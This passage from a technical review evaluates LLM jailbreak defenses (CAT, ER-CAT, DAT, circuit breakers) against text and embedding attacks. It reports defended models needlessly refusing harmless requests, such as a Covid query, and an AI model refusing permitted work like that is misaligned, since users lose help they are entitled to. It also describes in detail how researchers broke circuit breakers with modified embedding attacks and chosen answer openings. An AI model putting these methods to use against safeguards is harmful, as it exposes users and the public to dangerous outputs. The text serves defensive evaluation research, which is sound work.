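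The ASR in this experiment comes from a weak test, which tries six fixed templates on each of 9,160 examples and counts a success if any template works. The version trained on fixed injections had an ASR of 1.8% on this test but 85% to 95% under adaptive attacks. The gap between 1.8% and 2.2% is therefore little evidence about which model would better resist a determined attacker. The test's templates also resemble the ones in the baseline's training data, which probably gave the baseline an advantage. Chen and colleagues do not report adaptive attacks on the six embedding-trained versions, so their experiment does not show whether embedding training would have helped against those attacks.

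The setup also differs from CAT in ways that could explain the poor results. CAT shifts every embedding of the request, while Chen and colleagues optimized only ten inserted vectors. Their optimizer moves each number in a vector by roughly the learning rate, 0.0005, per step, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would have moved at most about 0.3 after ten steps. If the model's embeddings are about as long as those of R1-Llama, roughly 1.3, the vectors stayed close to the common words where they started and probably reached few other tokens. The trials also kept DPO's insecure reference, which gives the reference model the attacked input. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this made their training unstable, and Chen and colleagues' text experiments improved when they switched to the clean input. They did not report a trial that combined embedding attacks with the clean reference.

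## Why embedding training protects against text attacks, and where the protection stops

CAT protected models well against GCG, even though its embedding shifts are probably too small to reach another token's embedding. It was much less reliable against PAIR. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory*, explain the protection with a theorem showing that, in a simplified transformer, training against larger embedding shifts lowers an upper bound on the error under attack. The developers of Distributional Adversarial Training, a newer defense, attribute the failures to training data that covers too few of the ways people phrase a request.

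### A rule learned from the prompt

A real transformer is too complicated for this kind of proof, so Fu and Wang study one with a single attention layer and no softmax. Its task is in-context linear regression, where the prompt lists inputs with their answers and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. If the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the rule is to multiply by 3, and the answer for 4 is 12. In the general version, each input $x$ is a vector of $d_0$ random numbers and its answer is $y = w^\top x$. The hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the $N$ examples rather than memorize it.

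The model first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W$, much as a language model turns a token into a vector. During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by at most $\epsilon$, and the model is trained to predict well despite the shifts. At test time, the attacker changes the inputs before the embedding step, but only in the last $M$ examples and by at most $\rho$ each. The altered examples stand for a jailbreak suffix, and a wrong prediction stands for a harmful answer. The theorem therefore addresses the question CAT raises, whether training against shifted embeddings helps against changed inputs.

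### The bound

For the trained model $\theta_*$, Fu and Wang prove that

$$R(\theta_*) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

Here $R$ is half the average squared error under the strongest attack the test permits, and $d$ is the length of an embedding. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches vectors along each of its $d$ main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The $O(\cdot)$ notation omits constants that depend on the input distribution. The training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound. Fu and Wang write that this "clearly explains" why CAT protects against jailbreaks made of real tokens.

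A small example shows how far we can rely on the bound. Suppose the embeddings have four numbers, all four singular values equal 1, and nobody attacks at test time ($\rho = 0$). The leading term is then $4/(1+\epsilon^4)$. It is 4 without adversarial training, 2 at a radius of 1 and about 0.24 at a radius of 2. At 0.05, the radius Fu and Wang use for real models, it is still 4.00 after rounding.

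The actual error can be calculated too, if the four input numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1, $W$ leaves them unchanged and the prompt contains very many examples. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then reduces to

$$\hat y = \frac{w^\top x}{1+4\epsilon^2}.$$

The model gives the correct answer divided by a number that grows with the training radius.

| Training radius $\epsilon$ | Leading term of the bound | Prediction as a share of the correct answer | Actual error without an attack |
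|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 99% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 6% | 1.77 |

As the radius grows, the leading term of the upper bound falls but the actual error rises. This is possible because the bound only limits how large the error can be. Training has made the model rely less on every example in its prompt, whether or not an attacker has altered it. At a radius of 1, an attacker who shifts some examples moves the prediction only a fifth as far as before, but the prediction is also only a fifth of what it should be. This trade is worth making when the attacks are strong enough. Chen and colleagues found that using more embedding attack steps when training a real model similarly lowered the attack success rate but damaged the model's other abilities.

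The hidden constants weaken the bound further. In this case they add 4 at every radius, so the bound never falls below 4. A model that ignored its examples and always answered 0 would have an error of only 2 under any attack, so the bound cannot distinguish a robust, accurate model from one that ignores its input. The constants also depend on the number of input dimensions, so a toy case with four dimensions cannot show whether 0.05 is a large or small radius for a real model.

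### Does the theorem apply to real text attacks?

In the theorem, the test attacker shifts inputs by continuous amounts, whereas a text attacker has to replace whole tokens. Fu and Wang connect the two by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a single 1 among zeros. Replacing one token with another moves this vector by $\sqrt 2$. A test radius of that size would allow every possible swap, along with many inputs that don't correspond to any text. A guarantee against all of these inputs would also cover the real tokens, so testing on continuous inputs is not a weakness in itself.

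The theorem also assumes that an embedding has no more numbers than the input. Real models easily meet this condition under the one-hot reading. Llama 3 70B, for example, turns a vector of about 128,000 numbers into one of 8,192.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs instead of one-hot vectors, and squared error stands in for a harmful answer. The regression task has no equivalent of refusing a request, and the model has no softmax or further layers.

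One step of the proof appears to leave out a factor of $M$. An attacker who shifts $M$ of the $N$ examples in the worst direction moves the prediction in proportion to $M/N$, so the squared error should grow with $M^2/N^2$, but the bound contains $M/N^2$. Restoring the factor would make long attacks look more dangerous but would not change the role of $\epsilon$.

The other difficulty is that training can also change $W$. In the toy case, doubling all four singular values at a radius of 1 raises the leading term from 2 to about 3.8. Training could therefore help a model withstand shifts of a fixed radius by enlarging its embeddings, so that the shifts are relatively smaller, instead of making it less sensitive to attacks. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it treats a quantity that contains $W$ as a constant. It probably didn't happen in Fu and Wang's experiments with language models,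 because their regularized training changed the average singular value by less than 2%.

The theorem gives a plausible mechanism, in which embedding training makes a model respond less strongly to any single part of its prompt. This is not enough to explain CAT's results, because the theorem does not predict how much the success rate of a text attack should drop or rule out that the drop comes with a loss of usefulness.

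*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), an earlier paper by Fu, Wang and two colleagues, gives a theorem for training on text suffixes instead of embeddings. It uses the same kind of regression task, and its bound depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where the two $M$s count the altered examples at test time and in training. If the test suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix has to become only twice as long to keep this ratio the same. In experiments on open language models, attack success rates rose with the ratio, which is consistent with the theory. In the embedding theorem, training shifts every example, so the developer chooses the radius instead of a suffix length.

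### Evening out the embedding matrix

The bound also suggests a way to improve CAT. Its numerator grows with the large singular values of $W$, and its denominator shrinks with the smallest one. If the four singular values were 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 instead of all 1, the leading term without adversarial training would be 289 instead of 4. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty for unevenness to the CAT loss,

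$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the method embedding-regularized CAT (ER-CAT).

They trained six open chat models with CAT and with ER-CAT, running 60 updates with eight attacked requests in each. They then tested the models on 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench with six attacks, all of which produce text:

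- GCG, BEAST and GCQ search for suffixes. GCQ resembles GCG but works from queries to the target model.
- An attack by Zhu and colleagues, also called AutoDAN but unrelated to the genetic algorithm of that name, writes a readable suffix one token at a time.
- DeepInception places the request inside a fixed role-play story.
- PAIR ran for ten rounds.

For each attacked prompt, Fu and Wang generated five answers and reported the average share that the HarmBench judge marked as harmful. They measured usefulness as a length-corrected win rate, the share of ordinary requests on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the figures for the original model, then after CAT, then after ER-CAT.

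| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% | 64.4%, 7.8%, 16.0% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% | 56.0%, 12.2%, 16.2% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0%, 23.6%, 15.6% | 24.2%, 13.4%, 4.6% | 86.7%, 67.5%, 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 41.8%, 5.0%, 3.8% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% | 46.2%, 15.2%, 13.6% | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% |
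| Gemma 2B | 41.8%, 18.0%, 16.0% | 21.0%, 4.4%, 3.6% | 64.0%, 41.8%, 40.4% |

CAT again gave substantial protection against text attacks. Averaged over all six attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 8% on Vicuna and from 60% to 5% on Mistral. CAT helped Llama 2 much less, with the average falling from 21% to 12%. BEAST's success rate on Llama 2 barely changed, from 18.2% to 17.2%, and GCQ's rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT cut GCG's success rate on the same model from 42.5% to 5%. They trained for 780 updates, against 60 here, so models described as "trained with CAT" can differ a great deal.

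The averages also understate what a persistent attacker could do. On Vicuna after CAT, 12.6% of the answers under GCG were harmful, but 31% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in five tries. The GCG runs were fairly weak, with 64 candidates per step instead of the usual 512.

CAT made some models much less useful. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and some of its apparent robustness may have come from this drop, since a model that answers most questions badly will also give fewer answers that a judge recognizes as harmful. Fu and Wang had already relaxed the thresholds that Xhonneux and colleagues set for the toward and away terms, because Vicuna's win rate was only 24% with the original settings. The relaxed thresholds helped on four of the six models and hurt slightly or moderately on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

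Attacks succeeded less often after ER-CAT than after CAT in 18 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, more often in 13 and equally often in 5. Fu and Wang point to Vicuna and Mistral, where ER-CAT was nearly twice as useful as CAT at similar robustness, and to Llama 2 and Qwen, where it was more robust at similar usefulness. But on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded twice as often after ER-CAT as after CAT. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT lowered the win rate by 16 points more than CAT did, with little change in robustness, and on Gemma the two methods were about equal.

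It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the gains, because Fu and Wang also changed a weight in the CAT loss, from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. When they varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$, from 0.2 to 1.0, the results showed no clear trend. Vicuna's win rate stayed between 57% and 70%, and GCG's success rate stayed between 12% and 17% except for one run at 30%. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimizer cancels much of the effect of $\beta$ because it rescales the gradients. A simpler possibility is that the change in the other weight produced most of the improvement. Training with that weight at 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two explanations, but they do not report such a run.

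### Requests outside the training data

The regression theorem does not address unfamiliar kinds of prompts, which real defenses face. Fu and Wang average the training error over every possible task and draw the test prompts from the same distribution, so only the attacker's shifts are new to the model at test time. A developer of a real defense has only a list of harmful requests, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, each written in one or two ways.

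The Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) paper, published in February 2026, treats this as the main problem. It notes that adversarially trained models still fail against simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. These changes require no gradients or search, and they produce ordinary sentences that a user could have written without intending an attack. The paper argues that adversarial training has concentrated on finding stronger attacks near each training prompt and has neglected the choice of prompts.

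In the notation of adversarial training, the problem lies in the average over the data and not in the search for the worst change $\delta$. Let $\tilde q$ be the distribution of natural prompts $x$ paired with harmful answers $y$, and let $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ be the loss under the strongest permitted attack. The aim is a low value of

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],$$

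but training lowers the average only over the prompts in the dataset. A better search for $\delta$ improves the estimate of $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ at each of those prompts. It does nothing directly for a past-tense version that the dataset lacks, because that version differs in many tokens and may lie far outside the region that the attack explores.

### How Distributional Adversarial Training works

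DAT fills in the missing prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. DAT gives the diffusion model a harmful answer with the prompt left blank, and the model fills in a request that might naturally have led to that answer. Repeating this yields many differently worded requests for the same harmful content.

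From 1,000 generated prompts per harmful behavior, the program then keeps the 16 most likely to make the model under training give the harmful answer. These prompts sound natural and already come close to working.

It then runs continuous adversarial training on them, with toward and away terms like those of CAT. Half of the training data consists of ordinary requests, and a penalty on these keeps the model close to its original behavior.

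A short theorem states when the generated prompts can replace real ones. If the loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2B\kappa.$$

$R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average taken over the generated prompts. $\kappa$ measures how far the distribution of generated prompts is from that of real ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If $B = 10$, the two averages differ by at most 1 when $\kappa = 0.05$, but they could differ by 10, half the range of the loss, when $\kappa = 0.5$. The theorem is useful only if the diffusion model imitates real requests well, which the theorem does not prove.

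### Results with and without the new prompts

DAT's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with five attacks. Two were GCG and PAIR. The third sampled 1,000 answers to the unaltered request, and the fourth, Best-of-N, tried 1,000 randomly garbled versions of it. The fifth, inpainting, used prompts from a diffusion model, similar to those in DAT's training. The table gives the attack success rates on Llama 3, with the at-least-one rate in the last column. MixAT, one of the defenses compared, combines text and embedding attacks during training.

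| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Direct, 1,000 tries | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 33% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 1% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 4% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

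CAT resists GCG slightly better than DAT does, but it is much weaker against inpainting, which succeeds on 88% of requests against CAT and 32% against DAT. Inpainting's success against CAT must come from the wording of its prompts rather than from repeated tries, because 1,000 direct tries and 1,000 garbled versions both failed on every request.

A small training radius does not explain the gap either. DAT's developers set the radius of the embedding attack to ten million for both CAT and DAT, so only the number and size of the steps limited how far a vector could move. If the program scales each step to a fixed length, CAT's 20 steps of size 0.1 could move a vector a distance of 2, slightly more than the roughly estimated 1.8 between the embeddings of unrelated tokens. This is evidence that a larger radius alone would not close the gap. Even with a large radius, a search aimed at one harmful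 answer may never pass near the wordings people use.

Removing one part of DAT at a time shows that it needs both the diffusion prompts and the embedding attack. Training on the diffusion prompts alone lowered inpainting's success rate to 23%, but garbled requests still worked 88% of the time. Adding the embedding attack cut the success rate of garbled requests to 0% and GCG's from 20% to 8%, though inpainting's rose from 23% to 32%. Training with embedding shifts seems to protect against disturbances of familiar prompts, such as odd suffixes and scrambled letters, while training on varied prompts protects against unfamiliar wording.

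The choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. As DAT's developers raised the number of prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% to 22%, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered stayed about the same. When they trained on the 16 generated prompts least likely to draw the harmful answer, inpainting still succeeded 61% of the time. One well-chosen prompt therefore did more than 16 poorly chosen ones. (The 22% differs from the 32% in the table, perhaps because the comparisons used different training settings.)

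The results were stronger on Qwen2.5 14B, where at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT. DAT also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3 answered 66% before training and 46% after either CAT or DAT. Qwen answered 75% before training, 54% after CAT and 46% after DAT, so DAT made Qwen more robust than CAT did but also caused more needless refusals.

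The Inpainting attack favors DAT because its prompts come from the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training data. DAT's lead over the other defenses depends almost entirely on this attack. On Llama 3, MixAT did better than DAT against GCG, PAIR and direct requests. The comparison also leaves out past-tense and translated requests, the examples that motivate DAT. A test with human paraphrases, or with prompts from a generator unrelated to the training, would show more clearly whether DAT teaches a model to recognize harmful requests in general or only those a diffusion model tends to write. All five attacks produce text, so DAT's scores don't measure how well it resists attacks that use free embedding vectors, even though its training uses embedding attacks.

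## The circuit breakers defense, tested twice in embedding space

Unlike R2D2, CAT, LAT and DAT, which compute attacks against the model while it trains, the circuit breakers defense trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states when it starts to write something harmful, whatever prompt led it there. In June 2024 its developers tested it with an unbounded embedding attack and reported that the attack usually failed. A month later, two other researchers modified the attack and broke the same models on every request.

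### Two losses and no attack

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of refusal training. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the model can still enter the hidden states that produce harmful text if an attack gets past the refusal. Because nobody can list all the prompts that might do this, the developers train on harmful answers instead of attacks, arguing that the hidden states behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that drew it out.

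The training uses two sets of text. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers in the circuit breaker set, and the developers removed those that closely matched HarmBench requests. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. A model that already refuses may not enter a harmful state when it reads a harmful request, so for such models the developers remove the request and keep only the harmful answer.

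Let $h$ be a hidden state of the original model and $h'$ the hidden state of the model in training, for the same text and layer. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h^\top h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \|h - h'\|_2.$$

The program applies $L_{\text{break}}$ to the circuit breaker set, measuring how far the new hidden state still points in the old direction. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $h'$ is $(4, 3)$, the loss is 0.96. If $h'$ is $(-4, 3)$, the two are perpendicular and the loss is 0. The loss stays at 0 for any larger angle, so training stops pushing $h'$ away from $h$ at that point. The loss doesn't specify where the new hidden state should go, which is probably why these models often produce garbled text instead of a polite refusal. $L_{\text{keep}}$ applies to the retain set and grows with any change in the hidden state.

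At step $t$ of $T$, the program minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{break}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}}.$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ is 10, so the weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. Early updates mostly disrupt harmful states, and later ones increasingly protect harmless states. $L_{\text{break}}$ acts on layers 10 and 20. Training runs for 150 steps and takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, which is less time than Xhonneux and colleagues measured for a single R2D2 update.

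To check the effect, Zou and colleagues gave the defended Llama 3 model the first words of a harmful answer and compared its hidden states with the original model's. The directions of the hidden states diverged sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still reading those words. On Mistral, with a different prompt, the disruption began only after the model had started writing.

This makes the defense awkward to test. The usual attack objective rewards a compliant opening, but a model with circuit breakers can produce that opening and then become incoherent. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the answer than it is for a model that normally refuses from the first word.

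### The original claim

Zou and colleagues' embedding attack adds free vectors after the request and optimizes them by ordinary gradient descent, using the same loss as GCG. The vectors start as the embeddings of a row of x's. The attack success rate (ASR) was 15.7% and 9.6% on the Mistral and Llama 3 models with circuit breakers, compared with 92.1% and 80.4% on the original models. Zou and colleagues describe the threat model as unrealistically strong but use the result as evidence of robustness near the worst case, along with a comparison in which R2D2 did worse under most attacks.

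Two other results in the paper suggest that the search was weak. The embedding attack failed on about a fifth of the requests to the undefended Llama 3 model, although an attacker who can choose any embedding vectors should be able to break an undefended model almost every time. On the Mistral model with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests, more than the embedding attack. The set argument does not strictly cover PAIR, but an attacker who can choose any vectors should not do worse than one limited to text.

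### Three changes to the attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious because researchers in other fields expect unbounded continuous attacks to succeed every time. They kept the developers' code, models and HarmBench judge and changed three things.

- They replaced ordinary gradient descent with the signed update, because the original attack was very sensitive to the step size. They left the step size as it was.
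- They started the vectors from the embeddings of a sentence that asks the model to comply. With the original start, the models often produced the compliant opening and then continued with more x's.
- They generated an answer after every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the request as broken if the judge marked any of them as harmful.

The table shows the ASR after each stage. Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the new settings, and they used the first starting sentence they tried.

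| Attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 answers judged | 100% | 100% |

### Better search or more generous counting

The first two changes improve the search without changing the scoring. They added about 42 percentage points on each model, so the original figures greatly understated what one optimized set of vectors could do. Much of the improvement may come from the starting point, since the x's show that the old search already found the compliant opening on some requests but lost the answer after it. Schwinn and Geisler do not report the effect of each change separately.

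The third change added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, mostly by giving each request more chances to count as a success. If the original attack on Llama 3 had been allowed 20 independent tries at 9.6% each, at least one would have succeeded on 87% of requests. For Mistral the figure would be 97%. The real tries are not independent, because some requests are harder than others and the 20 answers come from nearby points in one run. Still, much of the gap between 9.6% and 100% could come from the extra tries rather than a better search. No run combined the original attack with the new counting.

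Judging several answers per request is also partly a way to search for a good one. Each answer comes from a different set of vectors, and the set with the lowest loss may not give the best answer, since an attack can overfit to the opening. Someone running the model at home can read 20 answers and keep the useful one, so 100% is the relevant rate for that attacker. But it isn't comparable to the 9.6% rate, which was measured with one answer per request.

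More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In Gao's tests, the HarmBench judge wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers 97% of the time, if its errors were independent. Schwinn and Geisler checked for this by reading 20 random answers and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, though other answers to the same request really were harmful. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had marked as harmless, and concluded that the ASR was probably not too high. The check is reassuring, but the sample is small, and one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 25%.

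### When every model scores 100%

Schwinn and Geisler used the same attack and scoring on Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers. The attack success rate was 100% on all three. They stress that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers.

At that ceiling, the test cannot rank defenses. A defense that made attacks ten times harder and one that did nothing would both show 100% attack success, given enough steps and tries. The result shows that circuit breakers do not stop a determined attacker who has the weights, but it does not show whether models with circuit breakers are harder to break than the others or just as easy. *Soft Prompt Threats* reached the same ceiling after running its attack for more steps on the hardened models.

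Schwinn and Geisler give no one-answer figures for undefended models, so the intermediate figures of 57.2% and 51.7% have no baseline for comparison, although they lie well below the ceiling. To rank the defended and undefended versions of a model, a tester could run both with one answer per request, or record how many steps the attack needs before the first harmful answer. A smaller radius or fewer free vectors would also make the test less severe. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence supports no universal ranking of defenses, because researchers test them under different access assumptions and attack budgets.

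Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing closed models and mostly relevant to open ones. They recommend the attack as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

A 100% success rate for embedding attacks therefore leaves open how well circuit breakers resist text attacks. The evidence from text attacks is also discouraging. Schwinn and Geisler mention testers who got past the defense by hand, for example by putting spaces into the harmful text. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which produces ordinary text, later succeeded every time.

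Circuit breakers do withstand some attacks that have less freedom. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that fixed edits to the hidden states unlocked a deliberately hidden ability in an ordinary model but failed after circuit breaker training.

### A stricter judge

The highest attack success rate depends on the judge as well as the attack. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested the released circuit breaker models with six versions of the embedding attack, which differed in step size, starting sentence and stopping rule. Each version ran for up to 1,000 steps on 41 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the most harmful of the six answers to each request. They scored these answers with the HarmBench judge and with StrongREJECT, a model that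 rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

| Model | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 85.4% | 41.5% |

Circuit breakers saved only four of the 41 requests on Llama 3 according to the HarmBench judge, but 25 according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to answers that begin compliantly and then turn into nonsense, which the HarmBench judge tends to mark as harmful because of the opening. Circuit breakers produce this kind of answer. The same pattern appeared with REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger variant of the text attack, whose success rate on the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers was 13.8% by the HarmBench judge and 3.8% by StrongREJECT.

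This suggests that an embedding attack can still distinguish a defended model from an undefended one if the judge considers the whole answer. This comparison is more controlled than the 2024 one because both versions of each model faced the same six attacks and the same scoring. The strength of the defense is still uncertain, because StrongREJECT may miss harmful answers and Simko and colleagues do not compare either judge with human ratings on these answers.

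Their search was also far from exhaustive. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, no version of the attack succeeded on more than 12% of requests, as scored by StrongREJECT, but the six versions together succeeded on 29%. Each version broke requests that others missed, so more versions would probably have raised the total. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more configurations and more tries could lead to high success rates.

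All these tests used the developers' released models, which may differ from what the published recipe normally produces. According to *AnchorRep* (2026), the released Llama 3 model scored 0.76 points higher than the original on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, although safety training usually lowers that score. When the researchers retrained a model with the official recipe, it scored 0.18 points lower than the original. They did not look for the cause. The difference concerns usefulness, but the released weights may also be unrepresentative of the method in other respects.

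### Harmless refusals and the choice of target

Within days of the release, a group of independent researchers tested the Llama 3 model in other ways, starting with how often it refused harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had reported that the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 real conversations from a collection called WildChat. The independent group found that it rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. They then roughly reproduced the smaller increase on a sample of 200 WildChat requests.

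| Model | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |

Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused more requests than the circuit breaker model on WildChat and far fewer on OR-Bench. After reading the WildChat refusals, the group concluded that most had little to do with danger. Claude often declined to write about copyrighted characters, for example, or asked for clarification, which was counted as a refusal. OR-Bench concentrates on requests near the line between harmless and harmful, where a safety defense is most likely to cause mistakes. The circuit breaker model refused a request for help with Covid, apparently because the user had added that the help should not break the law.

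One commenter doubted that the model was simply matching alarming words, since it also refused harmful requests without such words and harmful requests in French. Another asked whether refusing suspicious requests was a problem at all. The group replied that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more readily, so some of the gain in robustness may come from a lower threshold for refusal. The embedding results are open to the same objection, because none of those tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests.

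The group also varied the opening that the attack tried to force the model to produce. Every optimized attack in the original evaluation had targeted a standard compliant phrase. On one request, that phrase and two alternatives failed, but a fourth opening, which began directly with the first item of a numbered list, produced a jailbreak. The group called this a moderate vulnerability. In a third test, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be harmful and searched for a text prompt that would give the safe model hidden states similar to the copy's. This attack also broke the defense easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent.

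The result with the numbered list drew the sharpest disagreement. A critic objected that the group had chosen the opening on the same request they tested it on, and that a person or a second model had to write a suitable opening each time. The critic cared about how much work the defense adds, and would consider it a very strong result if GCG needed four times as many runs per success against circuit breakers, with openings chosen by hand, and still worked only some of the time. The group answered that the fourth opening had taken little effort to find and that they knew of no model that resisted the whole range of possible openings. Another reader defended the use of a single case, arguing that a robustness method has to be judged by its worst case. The group still regarded circuit breakers as a major advance that generalized better than most defenses they had seen.

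A single request can show that a jailbreak exists, as can the 100% embedding results, but neither shows how much more effort the defense requires of an attacker. Estimating that effort requires measuring success at different numbers of tries. Hughes, who helped develop the Best-of-N attack, compared Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers in this way. He noted in an online discussion that the defense changed the initial success rate and also, slightly, the rate at which further tries added successes. Adversarial training against prompts filled with examples of compliance had changed only the initial success rate.

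## How the ranking of defenses changes with the attack

The ranking of defenses can change with the attack, which matters to developers choosing among them. Few papers test several defenses on the same model with both text and embedding attacks, as checking for such changes requires. The paper that introduced circuit breakers includes this comparison, as do two papers from 2025. The large comparisons in the MixAT paper and in the 2026 tests of Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) use only text attacks.

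### R2D2 and circuit breakers on Mistral

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with R2D2 on Mistral 7B. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral and circuit breakers from the chat version. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as scored by the HarmBench judge.

| Attack | Kind | Original chat model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
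| Human-written jailbreaks | Text | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% |
| TAP prompts built on another model | Text | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| PAIR | Text | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| GCG | Text | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Multilingual attack | Text | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Prefilling | Start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Free embedding vectors | Embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
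| Shift along refusal directions | Hidden state | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers did better than R2D2 in eight of the ten rows, including the embedding and hidden-state attacks. R2D2 led only under the multilingual attack and under GCG, the attack it had trained on, so a tester who used only GCG would have picked R2D2. Its lead under GCG is doubtful, though. If the GCG test covered the 320 text requests in HarmBench's test set, 25 attacks succeeded against R2D2 and 36 against circuit breakers, and two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

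The two defenses therefore ranked in the same order under the embedding attack as under most of the text attacks, but the embedding attack used a weak search that Schwinn and Geisler later improved. They did not run the improved search on R2D2, so how the two defenses would rank under a stronger embedding attack is unknown.

Zou and colleagues also tested a third defense, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states during generation and stops the answer if they look harmful. On Mistral, the better of two such probes had a lower attack success rate than circuit breakers under the embedding attack (13.0% against 15.7%), but a higher one under GCG (14.6% against 11.2%) and the TAP prompts (26.2% against 17.5%).

 

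Circuit breakers had a lower attack success rate than probes in all five Llama 3 tests. Probes did slightly better on Mistral, but they had an easier test because none of the attacks was designed to fool the probe as well as the model.

### Seven defenses in three tests

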